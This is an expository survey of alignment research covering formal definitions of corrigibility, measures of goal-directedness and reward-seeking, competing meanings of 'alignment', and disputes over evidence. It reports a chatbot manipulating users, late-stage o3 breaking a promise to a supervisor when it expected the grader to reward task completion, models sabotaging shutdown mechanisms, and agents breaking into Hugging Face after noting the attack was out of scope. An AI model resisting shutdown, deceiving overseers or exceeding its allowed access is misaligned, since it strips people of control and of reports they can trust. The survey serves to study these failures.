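In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start from the four conditions for corrigibility that Soares and his colleagues listed in 2015 and look for a definition exact enough to prove theorems with. They imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot acts first and may manipulate the user. The user then either asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the chatbot either complies or finds a way to carry on.

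Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

1. It always shuts down when the user asks, even in situations where that user would not normally ask.
2. It keeps the user vigilant, meaning that the user asks for a shutdown whenever stopping looks better than continuing, given what the user knows.
3. It is cautious, meaning that the user can always shut it down without expecting to lose by it.

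Without the third condition, a system could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt proved that a system meeting all three will not leave its user worse off on average.

They compared this definition with two others. A system is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the user, whether or not the user asks. "Non-obstruction", which the alignment researcher Alex Turner had proposed in 2020, requires that if people changed their minds, the system would still serve them at least as well as shutting down would.

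Suppose that talking to the chatbot is worth 1 to half its users and −1 to the other half, and that a shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that never manipulates anyone and always obeys will keep talking to the first group and shut down for the second, for an average value of 0.5. Another chatbot manipulates all its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It also averages 0.5, and both chatbots are shutdown aligned. But if the users came to care only about being obeyed, the second chatbot would be worth −1 to them, and it is obstructive because that is worse than a shutdown.

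Every shutdown instructable system is also shutdown aligned, but the example shows that the reverse is false. Carey and Everitt also proved that a system meets the first two conditions exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that leaves the user vigilant. This partly confirmed a conjecture that corrigibility is the only way to avoid obstructing people. Turing had proved equivalences of this kind for computability, but Carey and Everitt's is more limited because it leaves out caution.

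The new definition permits some manipulation, which the 2015 list ruled out altogether. A shutdown instructable system could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they still gained overall. The 2015 list also concerned what a system *attempts* to do, whereas Carey and Everitt preferred to define the property by behavior so that testers could check it without looking inside the system.

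Checking whether a system meets Carey and Everitt's definition is still difficult, because "vigilant" and "cautious" both depend on what is good for the user. As they point out, designers who knew that could simply build a system to pursue it. The definition is more useful as a standard for judging proposals. For example, Armstrong's method of making an AI indifferent to its shutdown button meets only a weaker version of the standard, and only under strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt also left "shutdown" undefined. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had already handed its work to others.

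Later work on corrigibility used other definitions. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, treats corrigibility as a property of a goal, whereas Carey and Everitt treat it as a property of a system and its user. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels, and describes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible one. Roughly, the AI pursues the reward it would expect if it could prevent all changes without giving anything up, so it gains nothing by preventing them. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) rates twelve language models from six providers on how far they comply with users' instructions, which it treats as an observable behavior related to corrigibility. High compliance is not always good, because a model that complies with everyone is easy to exploit.

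### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a score for how much assuming a system has a goal improves predictions of its behavior. In their example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time.

Someone with no theory of the mouse would give each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes could give the correct direction 0.8. MacDermott and colleagues score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

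- Assuming the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable. When the goal is unknown, the method tries many possible goals and keeps the one that best predicts the mouse's behavior.

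In a small simulated world with a cliff, agents scored lower the more often they acted at random. Agents that performed perfectly also scored lower if their goal was easy, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. Yudkowsky's bits of optimization power were also lower for easy goals.

Users of the measure must decide which facts about the world a goal can concern. If these include the system's own actions, every system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score, just as every rock maximizes some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. But if the chosen facts leave out the system's real goal, the score will be misleadingly low. They conclude that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal, and the system may still have one.

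They also proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow as toward next week. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. This bears on the 2021 review's requirement that goal-directed systems consider the distant future.

Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind worked on this measure and then helped to develop a different one. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier measures, including MacDermott's, failed to separate a system's goal-directedness from its ability. They defined goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

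goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 cm. A model that is capable of reaching 17 cm but averages only 16 cm scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A weaker model scores 1 if it averages 16 cm and can't do any better.

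The two measures can give the same mouse different scores. A mouse that finds the cheese only 80% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell is doing its best, so it scores 1 on the 2025 measure. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that still goes the wrong way 20% of the time scores 0.6. Both score 0.19 on the 2024 measure. The newer definition is closer to the one in the 2021 review, which counted even a poor chess player as goal-directed.

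To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first tested each skill separately. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of a block from imprecise measurements, which it could repeat without limit. When they then gave the models a larger task that required the same skill, all of them took fewer measurements per block. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower without doing so.

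The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though newer models now outperform them all. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the four main tasks, which suggests the measure captures something general about a model. Spearman had drawn a similar conclusion from regularities in school marks. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues thought establishing the concept properly would take hundreds of tasks in many fields.

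The test also covers only the goal in the instructions. If a company trained its model to finish quickly, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal very well. This makes the test less useful for safety, because many worries about AI concern goals that nobody gave the system.

One way to look for such goals is to examine the system's internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioral tests with probes, which are simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. It tested whether probes could recover goal-relevant information before and after the agent reasoned about what to do. In the behavioral tests, irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected what the agent did. Alignment researchers had treated behavioral and internal definitions as rivals in 2021,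 and this study used both on the same agent.

### Measuring reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example was similarly ambiguous.

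Researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety group, and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Earlier writers had mostly restricted the term to reward during training, but this definition also covers seeking approval from graders in later tests and from monitors once a model is in use. It includes models that please the grader only to protect some other goal.

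Their experiment gives two copies of a model opposite false beliefs. One copy trains on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which state that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the style their documents attribute to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

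They contrasted the grader's preferences with another party's because changing the model's beliefs about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. When a model learned only that one party preferred a certain style, it often inferred that the others did too, so it might have adopted the style to please them. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well either, since the model might have recognized the test.

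Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its work only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

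| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. On neutral questions of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more often as training progressed, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

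This is strong evidence about the models in the experiment, because the researchers changed a belief and observed the effect. But it comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not easily tell whether the model was safe or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

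### Do the names create the confusion?

Turner, who had proposed non-obstruction, came to think that the vocabulary of alignment research was part of the problem. In 2024 he revived an old warning to AI programmers that naming a program's main loop "understand" may lead people to believe, from the name alone, that the program understands something. The proposed test was to call the loop something like G0034 and see whether anyone could still argue that it implements understanding.

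Turner listed many terms that he thought had this effect, including "agent", "power-seeking", "optimization pressure" and "mesa objective". "Reward", for example, sounds like something the system wants, but during training it is a number that determines how the system's settings change. Someone who thinks of it as a reward may assume, without evidence, that the trained system will try to get more of it.

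He also found it strange that people say they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they aren't sure what these are, and then start working on deconfusion. If the name is their main reason for believing there is something to define, more definitions will not help.

One reader agreed, comparing such people to someone who marks a dragon on a blank map, admits to not knowing what a dragon is, and then lists dragon subspecies. Another replied that current AI agents are already well described as pursuing goals, namely the instructions people give them. The word "goal" may work like "chair", which describes something well if it has roughly the right shape and people sit on it. The concept would then be useful even without an exact definition. This reader also thought that worrying about a vaguely understood danger becomes less strange as we learn more about it.

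Turner accepted that some of the terms are useful, and researchers can keep a suggestive word such as "reward" without assuming what it suggests. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier essay in which Turner argued that a system can earn high reward without any concept of reward, and they do not count such a system as reward-seeking. Researchers can then test whether a given model seeks reward. In 2024 Turner wrote that AI systems would probably not optimize for reward, but the late version of o3 is evidence that some come to pursue something close to reward.

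### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) examine studies that describe AI failures in human terms such as deception, scheming and self-preservation. They write that many of these studies use the same term but define it differently. For example, two tests of "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, have little in common. In one, the model mostly answers questions, and in the other it carries out tasks on a Linux computer. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so two teams could correctly report opposite findings about situational awareness.

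How researchers interpret shutdown resistance can affect their conclusions about safety. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through a series of tasks, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Gupta and colleagues describe this work as research on self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their tasks.

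The two explanations call for different responses. Clearer wording might be enough if the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. If they were protecting themselves, clearer wording might only hide the problem, and developers would have to change the models' goals. A regulator who read only that models "resist shutdown" could not tell which response was appropriate.

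Schlatter and colleagues' finding matters under either explanation, because a system that disables its off switch to finish a job can be as hard to stop as one that fears being switched off. The title of their 2026 paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, gives unfinished work as the cause. If the request to shut down was clear, a system that resisted it fails Carey and Everitt's first condition whatever its motive. It might still be corrigible in Christiano's broader sense if it had misread the instructions and was trying to help. Researchers could therefore agree about what the models did and still disagree about whether the models were corrigible.

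Different scoring methods can also produce different results from the same evidence. Gupta and colleagues looked at research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow material, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers using different judges and cut-off points, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless statements of unpopular taste in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study reporting a rate of 6% would therefore need to show that the result came from its particular training material rather than from unusual material in general.

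They propose that researchers state which of three claims they are making: that a model behaves in a certain way, that the behavior has harmful effects, or that they know its cause. Rajamanoharan and Nanda disputed the claimed cause but not that the behavior occurred. Højmark and colleagues' experiment supports a causal claim, since changing a model's belief changed its behavior.

One objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that industries used demands for more evidence to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that weak evidence can justify monitoring or further investigation, as long as nobody describes it as settled. They also accept that words such as "deception" help people notice problems and explain them to policymakers. They ask only that each study define such words concretely.

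### How "alignment" acquired several meanings

According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on preventing very advanced future AI from pursuing goals that conflict with human interests.

In 2018 Christiano proposed a narrower meaning, calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An AI that books a flight to the wrong city because it misheard the name is still aligned in this sense, but one that books the right flight only to win trust it plans to abuse is not.

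As companies began to release language models to the public, people also began to use "alignment" to describe how well a model behaves. OpenAI researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and are therefore "not aligned with their users". By this standard, the AI that misheard the city is misaligned, and the one secretly planning to abuse its user's trust looks aligned until it does so.

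Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts of alignment, which differ in what people want to align and what they want to align it with.

| Concept | What people want to align | With what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's behavior on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents facts |
| Social judiciousness | A system as people actually use it | An outside standard of what is good for society | A recommendation system spreads polarization |
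| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very advanced AI is optimizing for | Outcomes that do not include a takeover | An AI hides its goal until nobody can stop it |

They argue that these are rivals, because a step toward one can be a step away from another. A recommendation system that gets people to click as often as its developers intended succeeds at task reliability, but it fails at social judiciousness if it also makes users addicted or polarized. In another of their examples, developers might train a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of the text in which it reasons before answering. The text would look better to users, but the model might learn to hide its intentions, which would make a takeover harder to prevent.

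Jha and colleagues also discuss training models to invent fewer facts. This makes models more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but people worried about a takeover may object that it makes a dangerous system more competent. This example is weaker evidence of conflicting definitions, because the researchers disagree about what to do first. Making fewer mistakes does not change what a system is optimizing for, so it does not make the system more misaligned, though it does make an already misaligned system more dangerous.

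Some people think the three concepts rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues agree that some methods, such as removing harmful material from training data, can serve more than one of them, and they acknowledge that their own argument is conceptual. One question they propose for future research is how often training that reduces invented facts also makes models better at scheming. Researchers could measure this without settling the definitions.

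Each alignment concept also tends to come with a view of intelligence. Jha and colleagues connect task reliability with the idea that intelligence is competence, citing Legg and Hutter's definition and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI as examples. People concerned with an AI takeover more often equate intelligence with optimization. If these pairings hold, alignment researchers have inherited some of their disagreements from the older debate about intelligence.

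Jha and colleagues recommend giving narrower concepts their own names. "Preference alignment", for instance, could describe experiments on whether a current model has desirable preferences. Someone could then accept an experiment's result and still doubt that it bears on preventing a takeover. Carnap settled part of the argument over probability by giving separate concepts separate names. However, new names help only if people use them consistently, and researchers have already introduced "thick", "collective", "socioaffective", "decolonial" and "bidirectional" alignment.

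The distinction may also matter in law. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" but, according to Jha and colleagues, does not distinguish between their three concepts when it discusses audits. An auditor could test a model for demographic bias when the main worry was whether it could copy itself to other computers, or vice versa.

### Is alignment too vague to define?

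In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment is not well defined, even before the question of whether it is achievable. He considers two ways of defining it and finds problems with both.

One approach is to judge a system by its results, but a harmful result may be an accident, and a badly misaligned system may happen to do no harm. People can also decide afterwards that any bad result was "unintended". Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. Its developers would probably have called it aligned. If transformers later caused great harm, the same AI would count as misaligned under a standard based on results. Courts try to avoid this kind of hindsight in negligence cases by judging people by what they could have known when they acted.

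The other way is to fix a target in advance and compare the system with it. Großmann objects that human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time. AI systems can also change these values. If people who talk to AI every day become more willing to let it act on its own, the systems will have helped change the target that people compare them with.

Even a narrow target requires decisions that people may dispute. Researchers who tried to remove gender bias from a language system wanted to break its association between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

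One answer is to align AI with principles from a fair process, without expecting everyone to share the same values. Großmann considers this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but thinks it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Others propose managing conflicting aims together instead of resolving them. Großmann agrees this can produce useful systems, though people would have to keep making choices about values.

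These arguments show that people disagree about what AI should be aligned with, but that disagreement does not make alignment itself undefined. "Loyal" has a fairly clear meaning even though people disagree about whom to be loyal to. Christiano's definition similarly leaves the target to whatever a particular person wants. Its weakness is instead the lack of an agreed test for whether an AI is trying to do something.

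Some cases are clear without such a test. Großmann describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated OpenAI agents that in 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were taking part. METR called this a misalignment incident. Its judgment did not depend on how much harm the attack caused or require anyone to reconstruct the developers' intentions afterwards.
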